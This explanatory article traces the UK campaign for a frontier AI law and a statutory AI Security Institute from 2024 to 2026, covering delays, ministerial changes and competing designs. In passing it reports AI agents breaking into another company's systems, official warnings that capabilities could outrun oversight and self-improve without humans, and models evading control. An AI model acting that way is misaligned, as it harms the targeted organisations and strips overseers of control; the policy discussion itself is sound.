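# The campaign for a UK frontier AI bill and a statutory AI Security Institute

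## The 2024 promise, the AI Security Institute and how a UK bill becomes law

The campaign for a UK frontier AI bill brings together campaign groups, think tanks, MPs and peers. They want Parliament to put legal duties on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, rather than on everybody who uses AI. Many of these campaigners also want an Act of Parliament to set out the existence, duties or powers of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The Labour Party promised a law on frontier developers before it won the general election of July 2024. By early December 2026 its government, first under Keir Starmer and now under Andy Burnham, had introduced no such bill.

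### What Labour promised

In *Kickstart economic growth*, the chapter on the economy in its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise takes up half a sentence at the end of a paragraph about a new office to help regulators work faster. The rest of the sentence is about banning sexually explicit deepfakes.

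"Binding" in this wording means law, not another code of conduct. The duties would fall on a small number of companies that develop models, not on the hospitals or banks that use them. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, contrasted this narrow scope with the far broader scope of the European Union's AI Act.

Most of what a drafter would need is missing, though. Labour did not confirm which companies it had in mind, as another law firm, Akin, pointed out in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024). A bill would need to define them by the computing power used to train a model, the model's score on capability tests, the developer's revenue, or a list of names. Labour also left open the companies' duties, which could range from publishing a safety policy to asking permission before each release. It did not name an enforcer,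 which might be AISI, an existing regulator or a new one.

Peter Kyle, Labour's science and technology spokesman in opposition and technology secretary after the election, had been more specific. He had said that developers would have to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, test them under independent oversight and keep them secure. In February 2024, according to Bird & Bird, he described a statutory code that would oblige companies to share their test data. The day after the election, the newsletter Transformer listed among Labour's plans a law to make frontier companies release safety data and a statutory footing for the institute. The manifesto sentence includes none of these details, so campaigners can quote it for the principle of binding rules but have to rely on what Kyle and other ministers said elsewhere for the content.

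Akin noted that the outgoing Conservative government had also said it might introduce targeted binding requirements for the most advanced general-purpose systems, although it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

The law was meant to start from promises the companies had already made. Around the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below that level. Neither set of promises carries a penalty for a company that breaks it.

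Before the election, Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* reported that Labour would keep the voluntary codes and make sure that companies followed them. The government was still describing the plan that way in January 2025, when Kyle's department told MPs in a written answer that its proposals would build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments and put the institute on a permanent footing (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

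### The AI Security Institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

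The institute sat inside DSIT for its first two and a half years. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT, spread its functions across other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office announced the move in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Older descriptions of the institute, including some of its own, still place it in DSIT.

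The AI Security Institute is large for a body of its kind. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year, over £15 million for research grants, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, put the budget of the equivalent American agency at $10 million a year. It also said the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, presumably for several years, since that is more than three and a half times the annual figure. The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The newspaper didn't say what period the money covers, so the new annual budget is unclear, but £120 million would fund the institute for nearly two years at £66 million a year.

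Most of the institute's work is testing. Its researchers try to find out whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how easily a user can get round its safeguards, and whether it behaves as its developer intended when it acts on its own. They then suggest fixes to the developer, ideally before release. By April 2026 they had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer by Kanishka Narayan (2026), who is now the AI minister.

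The results also give ministers figures that do not come from the companies. In his *Artificial intelligence update* to Parliament (2026), Narayan cited AISI's finding that, every five months or so from late 2024 onwards, frontier models had become able to finish cyber tasks twice as long as before with the same reliability. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies.

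AISI has no legal powers, so it cannot require a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as dependent on developers' goodwill, an arrangement known as voluntary access. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. This had not happened before with an Anthropic model, ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received access. In October Narayan announced that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under what The Indian Express called voluntary agreements in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

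The institute also cannot punish anyone. DSIT said in the founding document that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

AISI also cannot stop a model's release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government what ministers could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model if AISI concluded that it posed a serious risk of helping users develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that laws for particular sectors give powers to act, such as the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and the legislation that protects against chemical and biological incidents. Those laws may be useful, but barring a company from selling to the government does not keep its model off the internet. Narayan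 named no power that would let AISI or a minister hold back a release.

The position had not changed by 30 November 2026, when Burnham warned of AI systems that could build their successors without human control. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The institute has no statutory footing, meaning no Act of Parliament sets out its existence, duties or powers. Ministers created it, renamed it in February 2025 and moved it to another department in 2026, all by administrative decision. They could shrink or close it the same way. Even the original promise of funding for the rest of the decade was conditional on the institute continuing to show that it needed the money.

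### From a promise to an Act

A manifesto has no legal force, but a promise in one can help a bill through Parliament. By a custom called the Salisbury convention, the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, does not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. The government could invoke this convention for a frontier bill close to the 2024 wording.

Ministers often begin with a consultation, in which they publish proposals, invite written responses and reply some months later. This step is optional for most bills. A government that consults must consider the responses honestly, but it can then reject all of them or drop the idea.

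The King's Speech, which ministers write, opens each parliamentary session and lists the laws they plan to bring forward. Campaigners watch it closely because a bill left off the list is usually hard to fit into that session. Ministers can still drop a listed bill or introduce an unlisted one. In July 2024 the speech referred to requirements for developers of the most powerful models but, as Leonard observed in *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*, did not announce an AI bill. Bird & Bird found nothing about the law's content in the speech or the briefing notes. Ministers' own speeches commit them to even less. Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary", which leaves the government to decide what is necessary.

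A government bill is the normal route to a law of this size. Government lawyers draft it and a minister introduces it in the Commons or the Lords. Members debate its principle at second reading, go through it line by line in committee, and can amend it again before a final vote. The other House then does the same, the two settle their differences, and the King gives his assent. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally has a majority there, so bills that ministers want nearly always pass. A session usually lasts about a year, though some run much longer. A bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses unless the House agrees to carry it over to the next. A short delay can therefore become a long one, because a bill that misses its place in one session has to compete for a place in the next.

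Anyone who does not want to wait can try to amend a bill that is already going through Parliament. The amendment has to fit the subject of that bill, which rules out most bills for most purposes. Ministers use this method themselves. In the Crime and Policing Act 2026 they took powers to bring unregulated chatbots under regulation, as a minister told MPs in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. Backbenchers and peers can table amendments too. The Lords is the better place to do so because peers can debate any amendment within the bill's scope and governments often lack a majority there. A government can outvote an unwelcome amendment in the Commons. If it loses in the Lords, the amendment becomes part of the bill, and the government must ask the Commons to remove it, offer a compromise or accept it.

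A private member's bill is introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as other bills, but the Commons normally sets aside only thirteen Fridays a session for these bills, and opponents can block one by speaking until time runs out. The government can also block one by doing nothing, and few pass without its support. Most serve to put a worked-out text on the record. A campaign group's own draft has no standing until a member agrees to introduce it.

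Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs or peers that investigate a subject, have influence but no legislative power. They question ministers in public and publish recommendations. By convention the government replies within about two months, and it can reject the recommendations. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, one committee chair asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether the voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering additional statutory requirements. Ministers were expected to reply but did not have to introduce a bill. A committee's report can still influence what ministers say. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, claimed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the principles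 in the report the committee had published two weeks earlier.

Ministers can therefore disregard almost everything on this route, at the risk of some political damage, except a defeat on a bill they want to pass or an Act that is in force. Many Acts let ministers decide when particular sections take effect, so an Act that has passed may not be fully in force.

### Four positions

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Those pressing the government disagree on much the same questions.

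- Supporters of a narrow frontier law want Parliament to do roughly what the manifesto promised, with enforceable duties on the developers of the most capable models and on nobody else.
- Supporters of prohibition want to outlaw the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks, and the campaign group ControlAI has written a draft, the *UK ASI Security Bill*, that lists dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computer systems independently.
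- Supporters of one law for all AI want a statute that also covers the ordinary systems that employers, police forces and public services already use.
- Opponents of a new bill favour point-of-use regulation, in which existing regulators deal with AI where people apply it, and ministers have leaned the same way: Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a question about statutory powers for AISI by saying that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

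## How and why the bill slipped, 2024 to 2026

### The first year: a short bill, then a bigger one

Ministers hedged the manifesto promise when they first included it in a government programme, the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. They promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Newspapers had reported days earlier that the speech would include an AI bill. The government named its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the same programme but gave the AI law no title or date.

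Peter Kyle was still planning to legislate. At the end of that month he told executives from large technology companies that the bill would be short and narrow, the Financial Times reported, and that he would not let it become a "Christmas tree" on which others could hang further rules. On 6 November, the day after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. Unnamed Labour sources later gave The Guardian a slightly different target, saying the original aim had been to publish the bill before Christmas 2024.

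In January 2025 ministers promised a public consultation on the legislation "shortly", but it never opened. A separate government consultation on AI and copyright, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, was about the use of creative works to train models and did not cover safety duties for frontier developers.

The government's tone changed the same month, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched a plan to attract AI companies and spread the technology through the economy. He said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. His statement can be read as a description of what AISI was already doing, or as a reason to delay regulation, since there is no clear point at which a government has understood a technology that changes every few months.

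The delay became public in February 2025. At the AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned European governments against heavy regulation, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit declaration. Three days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 24 February The Guardian reported, citing three Labour sources, that the bill would not reach Parliament before the summer because ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. The sources said ministers were also reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A government spokesperson replied that legislation was still coming and that the consultation would follow "in due course".

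Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that ministers seemed to be letting the bill slip in response to American criticism of European AI rules.

On 7 June 2025 The Guardian reported that Kyle had postponed the short bill, which would have required companies to hand over their models for testing. He now planned a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright, although less than a year earlier he had ruled out a "Christmas tree" bill loaded with extra measures. The new bill would come in the next parliamentary session, at least a year away.

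### From Kyle to Kendall to Burnham

Starmer moved Kyle to the business department in the reshuffle of 5 September 2025, before Kyle had written the bill, and replaced him with Liz Kendall, who had been work and pensions secretary. Within a fortnight the government signed a technology agreement with the United States during Trump's state visit, and American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. In October Kendall made her first large proposal on AI regulation, which would reduce companies' obligations by letting them test AI products in supervised trials with some existing rules temporarily relaxed.

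Parliamentary committees kept questioning ministers. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister under Kendall, gave evidence on 25 February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Kendall appeared before a Lords committee a week later. The 2025 plan had pointed to the next King's Speech for the bill, but that speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill, short or comprehensive.

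Mondaq's September 2026 legal overview, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, reported that peers were frustrated that the "comprehensive AI legislation" promised under Starmer had not materialised. It also reported no movement under his successor.

That successor, Andy Burnham, became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT, the department that was supposed to write the bill. On 8 July Kendall was still answering MPs' questions about the department's work (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Two weeks later peers asked an urgent question about its abolition. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the question put the new administration under pressure to explain its strategy and funding for AI and science.

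Burnham did promote the AI brief. Narayan became Minister for AI with the right to attend Cabinet. But Burnham later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to make the appointment, in remarks reported in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The Financial Times judged that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

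Events in the summer made that hard to sustain. On 4 September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Onwurah asked Narayan what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. On 16 September, Byrne wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September, denying that he had sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before. He instead enclosed an article he had written for The Times, and said that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This left a bill possible but committed the government to nothing. Proposals for a ban on superintelligence and for an emergency shutdown power also came out in September, and ministers rejected the shutdown power.

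*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. If that description is right, ministers were seeking through an amendment some of what the frontier bill was meant to provide. However, this is one journalist's reading, and the government has not presented the clause as a substitute for the promised bill. Downing Street's summary of the cyber bill at the end of November listed duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers but did not mention AI developers.

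On 20 November the government replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had called in September for a comprehensive AI law. The reply emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). So ten days before Burnham's warning, the government's written position was still to regulate AI at the point of use.

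### The letter, the committee and the Manchester Compact

The warning came at the end of four busy days. On Friday 27 November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, and officials took services offline. On Saturday Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. On Sunday he received a letter from AISI. On Monday 30 November he appeared for the first time before the Liaison Committee, a panel of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister.

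AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages aloud, which appear in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could ever build a more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the second, they wrote that they believed, again with high uncertainty, that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them if nothing changed.

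Some of the coverage made the letter sound firmer than this. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, attributed to AISI the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the committee's transcript, those words are Burnham's own, spoken between the two quotations. The report does quote a blunter line from the letter, in which AISI found "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

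Burnham told the committee that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI", and offered four principles for it. 10 Downing Street published them the same day as "guardrails":

- People must be able to control AI systems, notice when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers are managing those risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail missing from the written version.
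- AI should serve good ends such as science and medicine, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency. He accepted, though, that the world could not wait until then to act. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

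The principles overlap heavily with campaigners' proposals for a frontier bill, which typically include incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham only asked the companies to follow the principles, with no legal means of enforcement and no penalty for ignoring them.

Byrne pressed Burnham on this point in the committee, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asking whether the laboratories would go along with the principles. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories had told him that intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried". He described the four principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". His answer reasonably explained where the idea had come from, but it didn't address Byrne's question about compliance.

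He did not promise a British law in the exchange where he set out the principles. When asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter. He also said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contained ways of adding regulatory requirements, but accepted that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The magazine is small and only paraphrased his answer, so his exact wording matters less here than his general position. In its release, Downing Street likewise promised to pass the cyber bill but did not mention an AI bill. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, wrote the next day that Labour was still refusing to commit to new laws.

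The cyber bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government had not decided whether the new rules should cover its own services. After the attack on one of its largest departments, the government promised an amendment committing it to review the question.

On 2 December Narayan was advising people to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled the first, and Business Quarter reported that the government still had no timetable for AI legislation.

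### Why ministers kept putting it off

Ministers missed the first target around Christmas 2024, replaced the short bill in June 2025, left AI out of the King's Speech in May 2026 and put international agreement first in November 2026. No single explanation fits all four events, and a cause that explains one well may have had little to do with another.

The best-known explanation for the delay is alignment with Washington. It comes mainly from three unnamed Labour sources in The Guardian's February 2025 report. Onwurah endorsed it publicly, but she was inferring it from the delay and from what American politicians were saying, not reporting a decision she had seen.

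The timing fits well with the explanation that Trump's return to office delayed the bill in early 2025. Kyle was still promising a law the day after Trump's victory, and ministers were still promising a consultation in January. Within five weeks of the inauguration, Britain had sided with the United States in Paris and sources were describing the bill as stalled. Trump's return explains the missed Christmas target less well, because that date passed before he took office. His election in November might have caused the miss, but Kyle's public promise suggests that it had not yet changed the plan.

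By late 2026, alignment with Washington no longer fully explained the delay. In September Trump had dismissed the need for any guardrail on AI except a strong and smart president. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV contrasted that stance with Burnham's speech calling for international controls. Burnham would not have given that speech if his government's only aim had been to avoid disagreeing with Washington. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, so if British legislation has to wait for G20 principles, American reluctance can delay it even if no one in London chooses to align with Washington.

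The Guardian's sources also cited **fear of losing investment**. This is hard to separate from the Washington explanation, since most of the companies concerned are American, but more public evidence supports it. Starmer's January 2025 plan openly aimed to attract AI companies, and the investment announced during Trump's visit that September was something specific that ministers could lose.

This explanation can't really be tested against the dates, because ministers wanted investment in July 2024, when they promised the law, and in every month since. The motive became stronger as the sums grew, which makes it a plausible reason for continued caution, but a constant wish for investment cannot by itself explain why the bill stalled in early 2025 and not six months before. Ministers could also have acted on the fear that a narrow bill would drive companies away, even if that fear was mistaken.

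The **copyright dispute** is much better documented. Peers led by the crossbencher Beeban Kidron repeatedly amended the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons removed the amendments, and the bill went back and forth between the two Houses until June 2025. Mondaq called its long passage the last significant development in British AI legislation, even though the bill was not about regulating AI as such.

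The Guardian reported the new comprehensive bill in the week this dispute was reaching its end. An unnamed government source told the newspaper that ministers saw the bill as a vehicle for a copyright settlement, and the timing and proposed contents support that account. Ministers probably had a defensive reason for combining the subjects as well. After months of defeats in the Lords, they had good reason to expect that peers would try to attach copyright amendments to any AI bill, however narrowly drafted, and a combined bill meant having the argument only once.

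It also meant that the safety provisions now depended on settling a dispute between the technology companies and the creative industries that was not about catastrophic risk. Copyright is therefore the best explanation for the June 2025 decision, but it does much less to explain why no short bill had appeared by Christmas 2024, when the copyright consultation had only just opened.

**Competing legislative priorities.** Governments nearly always have more bills than time, so this explanation doesn't depend on inside sources. Mondaq used it in September 2026 to explain why a backbencher's bill on superintelligence was unlikely to get far. It is a weak explanation for the delay to the government's own bill, because the session that opened in July 2024 lasted about 22 months, nearly twice the usual length. In that time DSIT took a long and contentious data bill through Parliament and introduced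 the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Ministers announced their plans for the AI bill and the cyber bill in the same King's Speech and gave both to DSIT. They took sixteen months to introduce the cyber bill, which suggests that the department was slow, or stretched, even with a measure that ministers firmly supported. A shortage of drafters and parliamentary time could explain a delay of several months to the AI bill, but it can't explain why the bill was never introduced. That happened because ministers ranked it below the cyber bill.

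Campaigners often suspect that the companies talked ministers out of the bill. The companies did have access to ministers. Kyle was briefing their executives on the bill's contents within four weeks of taking office, but he reportedly told them that the law would go ahead in a narrow form. According to a Politico writer quoted by The Week, Narayan has kept his "good standing with the tech industry" as he has risen.

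The most specific concern on the record is about Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI plan of January 2025 and advised Starmer on AI. In her September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah objected that he had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made. Her complaint concerned ARIA's independence and public research money, and she did not allege that Clifford had worked against the frontier bill. The appointment was recent when she wrote, four months after the King's Speech that left the bill out.

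None of this shows that a company asked ministers to drop the bill, or that ministers agreed. Companies may well have lobbied in private, and that would be one way ministers came to fear losing investment, but on the public evidence it remains a suspicion. Burnham's claim that people in the laboratories now want intervention doesn't settle the question either, since a company can sincerely favour global guardrails and still oppose a British statute.

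The effect of ministerial changes on the bill is disputed. Kyle held the technology brief for fourteen months and Kendall for about ten, and then Burnham abolished the department. Each change meant that someone new had to decide whether to spend effort on a predecessor's promise. Abolishing the department also split up the officials who would have worked on the bill.

Turnover cannot have started the delay, because Kyle was in charge both when the short bill missed its target and when he replaced it. It fits later events much better, since the comprehensive bill was Kyle's plan and was missing from the first King's Speech after he left. Burnham, who then became Prime Minister, had by his own account doubted that AI needed a Cabinet minister. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted by The Week, wrote that it took the cyberattack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about the subject.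 That is a commentator's judgement, but it agrees with what Burnham told MPs.

The remaining possibility is that ministers no longer wanted the bill. The evidence for this is mostly official and attributed to named people. Feryal Clark's 2025 written answer in favour of existing regulators predates the September reshuffle, so the department was already talking about point-of-use regulation while Kyle was still planning a comprehensive bill. Kendall's proposal to relax rules in supervised trials went further in the same direction, and in November 2026 the government gave a parliamentary committee much the same answer as Clark's.

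Point-of-use regulation is compatible in principle with the narrow law promised in the manifesto, but ministers increasingly offered it as their answer when asked about duties on frontier developers. The government does not seem to have formally abandoned the manifesto promise, and Narayan's letter of September 2026 kept the option open.

A change of policy explains the delay from late 2025 onwards better than a wait for parliamentary time does. It is unclear why ministers changed their minds, but the wish to please Washington, the investment announcements and the bruising fight over copyright are all plausible reasons. Burnham has accepted that frontier development needs outside checks, an argument his predecessors tended to avoid in their later statements, but he has made a British law conditional on an international agreement that he hopes to reach in November 2027. By then the manifesto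 promise will be more than three years old, and the next general election will be less than two years away.

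## The case for a narrow law on frontier developers

The proposal closest to the 2024 manifesto would put legal duties on a few developers. These duties would apply to the model itself, regardless of how people later use it. Supporters' demands have grown since 2024, when they mostly wanted to make companies keep promises they had already made. By November 2026 a Commons committee was asking for a regulator that could pause a training run.

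### The short bill of 2024

Ministers never published the short bill that Kyle planned, so press reports are the main guide to its contents. Tech Monitor, citing a Guardian story of June 2025, reported that the bill would have applied to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and required companies to submit them to AISI for evaluation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) drew on earlier press reports, which said the bill was meant to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day.

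These accounts are compatible. The bill would have turned the Seoul commitments into duties to assess risks throughout a model's life and to decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded its developer's own risk limit. It would also have turned the Bletchley promise on testing into a duty to hand over models.

Before the 2024 election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already raised concerns about reports that AISI could not get access to some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. A duty on developers to hand over their models would have addressed that concern. But neither account of the bill mentions a power to delay a release after a bad test result. Without that power, AISI would have had the right to look for dangers but would still have relied on developers to act on them.

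The press reports don't give a size threshold either. Many small firms and universities have trained language models, so a bill covering all of them would have gone well beyond the manifesto's "handful of companies".

### The Tony Blair Institute's design

The Tony Blair Institute, the think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, published its design in September 2024, while DSIT was still drafting. Contributors included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, policy directors from Microsoft and Meta, and the AI policy manager of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. They did not necessarily endorse every point.

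The Tony Blair Institute gave the bill deliberately limited aims. It judged that the cyber, biological and national-security risks posed by the frontier systems of 2024 were too limited to justify restrictive regulation. It argued for a law because companies were spending billions of dollars on systems whose capabilities nobody could predict, and the government lacked the tools to assess them.

So the bill was mainly meant to build those tools. Well-resourced developers would have to manage the risks of their models, disclose what the models could and could not do, and report incidents after release. Developers with few resources would be exempt at first. The bill would make AISI an independent statutory technical body, but not a regulator. Outside assessors could do much of the testing to standards AISI had helped to develop, so AISI would not have to test every model itself. The companies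 would remain responsible for showing that their systems were safe.

Parliament would set the principles in the Act and leave most of the technical detail to ministers, regulators or expert bodies. They would later decide which models the law covered, what access evaluators needed and how companies should report, and they could revise those decisions without a new Act. The Institute pointed to recent legislation on automated vehicles as an example of this method.

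The Institute's support for a narrow bill was also conditional. It wanted the government to publish, alongside the bill, a timetable for dealing with other AI harms during the same parliament, and to give existing regulators much more money. It noted that ministers had allocated £10 million to improve those regulators' AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade. It suggested calling the measure a "frontier-AI safety bill" so that nobody would mistake it for a complete AI law.

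Enforcement is the weakest part of the design. AISI would report publicly on which companies were complying, and ministers might hold a temporary power to impose penalties until an existing or new regulator took over. But the Institute itself doubted that fines would change these companies' behaviour, or that Britain could block a worldwide release on its own. It still wanted penalties in the bill, largely as a signal. In one passage it gave the lack of similar American rules as a reason for "not regulating AI models at this stage", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper and may reflect its many contributors.

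The Institute advised ministers not to rush and suggested early 2025, around the Paris summit, as an ideal time to introduce the bill, but the bill stalled at almost exactly that time.

### Ritchie's argument in 2026

Oliver Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026) that the risks from frontier models are no longer limited. If they were, a law that mostly gathers information might be enough. Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, accepts that the manifesto promise relied heavily on hypothetical capabilities when Labour made it. He writes that the best systems of 2024 could just about search the web on their own. Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown security vulnerabilities, and the Chancellor was telling banks to prepare for a major security event.

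Ritchie is equally concerned about who made the decisions. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and chose which organisations could use it early to repair their defences. AISI examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in that choice. He thinks a regulator accountable to Parliament should have made it.

Mythos is good evidence that the hacking risk has arrived. It is much weaker evidence for two other dangers on Ritchie's list: help with biological weapons and models that evade human control. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to the second, but it was far from a permanent loss of control.

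Ritchie argues for regulating AI models as well as their uses, first because it is more efficient. If the government wants AI products to resist jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), it can ask a few developers, who have the expertise, to fix the problem once. Or it can ask thousands of businesses that have built products on those models, most of which can't fix it. He compares this with road safety, where the law covers both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts.

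He also argues that some harms begin in the model, so only its developer can prevent them. His examples include a model that starts sexual conversations with children and one that helps somebody hack a bank. Hospital and financial regulators can set rules for the organisations they supervise, but not for a criminal using a model at home.

The car comparison is helpful up to a point. Regulators can write a seatbelt standard because engineers know how to test one. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute thought the equivalent tests for AI were still immature, which was its main reason for keeping requirements out of the Act. Ritchie's answer is to start with the Seoul commitments, which the companies have already accepted. He would make them enforceable, with mandatory testing before release, under a new regulator separate from AISI.

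This puts him at odds with the Institute, which warned that not all of the voluntary commitments would translate easily into law. The Seoul text let each company decide what level of risk was intolerable. If an Act simply bound each company to its own policy, the company with the laxest policy would have the lightest duty, and any company could lighten its duty by rewriting its policy. Ritchie sees the danger of leaving this to the companies. He quotes Jack Clark's remark that if a change to one company's self-regulation matters so much, that is a "giant flashing sign" that the government should regulate it. But he does not say what limit a regulator should set instead.

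Ritchie thinks the policy would also win votes from people tempted by both Reform UK and the Greens. He cites polls in which 89% of the public wanted an independent AI regulator and 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, including 79% of those most hopeful about the technology. But the questions, as he describes them, were about AI regulation in general, so the results support one law for all AI at least as well as a law for a handful of companies. He also cites the think tank IPPR's view that ministers must do more to persuade people that AI could benefit them, but that argument is about public trust and doesn't settle what kind of law to pass.

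### The committee's ten gaps

Neither Ritchie nor the Blair Institute set out everything a regulator would need to do. The most detailed official attempt came from the committee that Byrne chairs, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the British system. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wants to fill them with an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI.

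The committee numbers the gaps but does not group them by stage. Several apply throughout a model's life, and the table places each one at the stage where it would matter most.

| Stage | Gap | Power or duty that would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | No definition of unacceptable harms or risks | Limits set by ministers, using technical evidence from AISI |
| Training and internal use | Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | A regulator's power to pause high-risk training and testing |
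| Training and internal use | Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels through which staff can raise concerns |
| Before release | No legal power to obtain access to models | A statutory right of access |
| Before release | No independent check on safety claims | A regulator's power to require verification, with proper access for outside evaluators |
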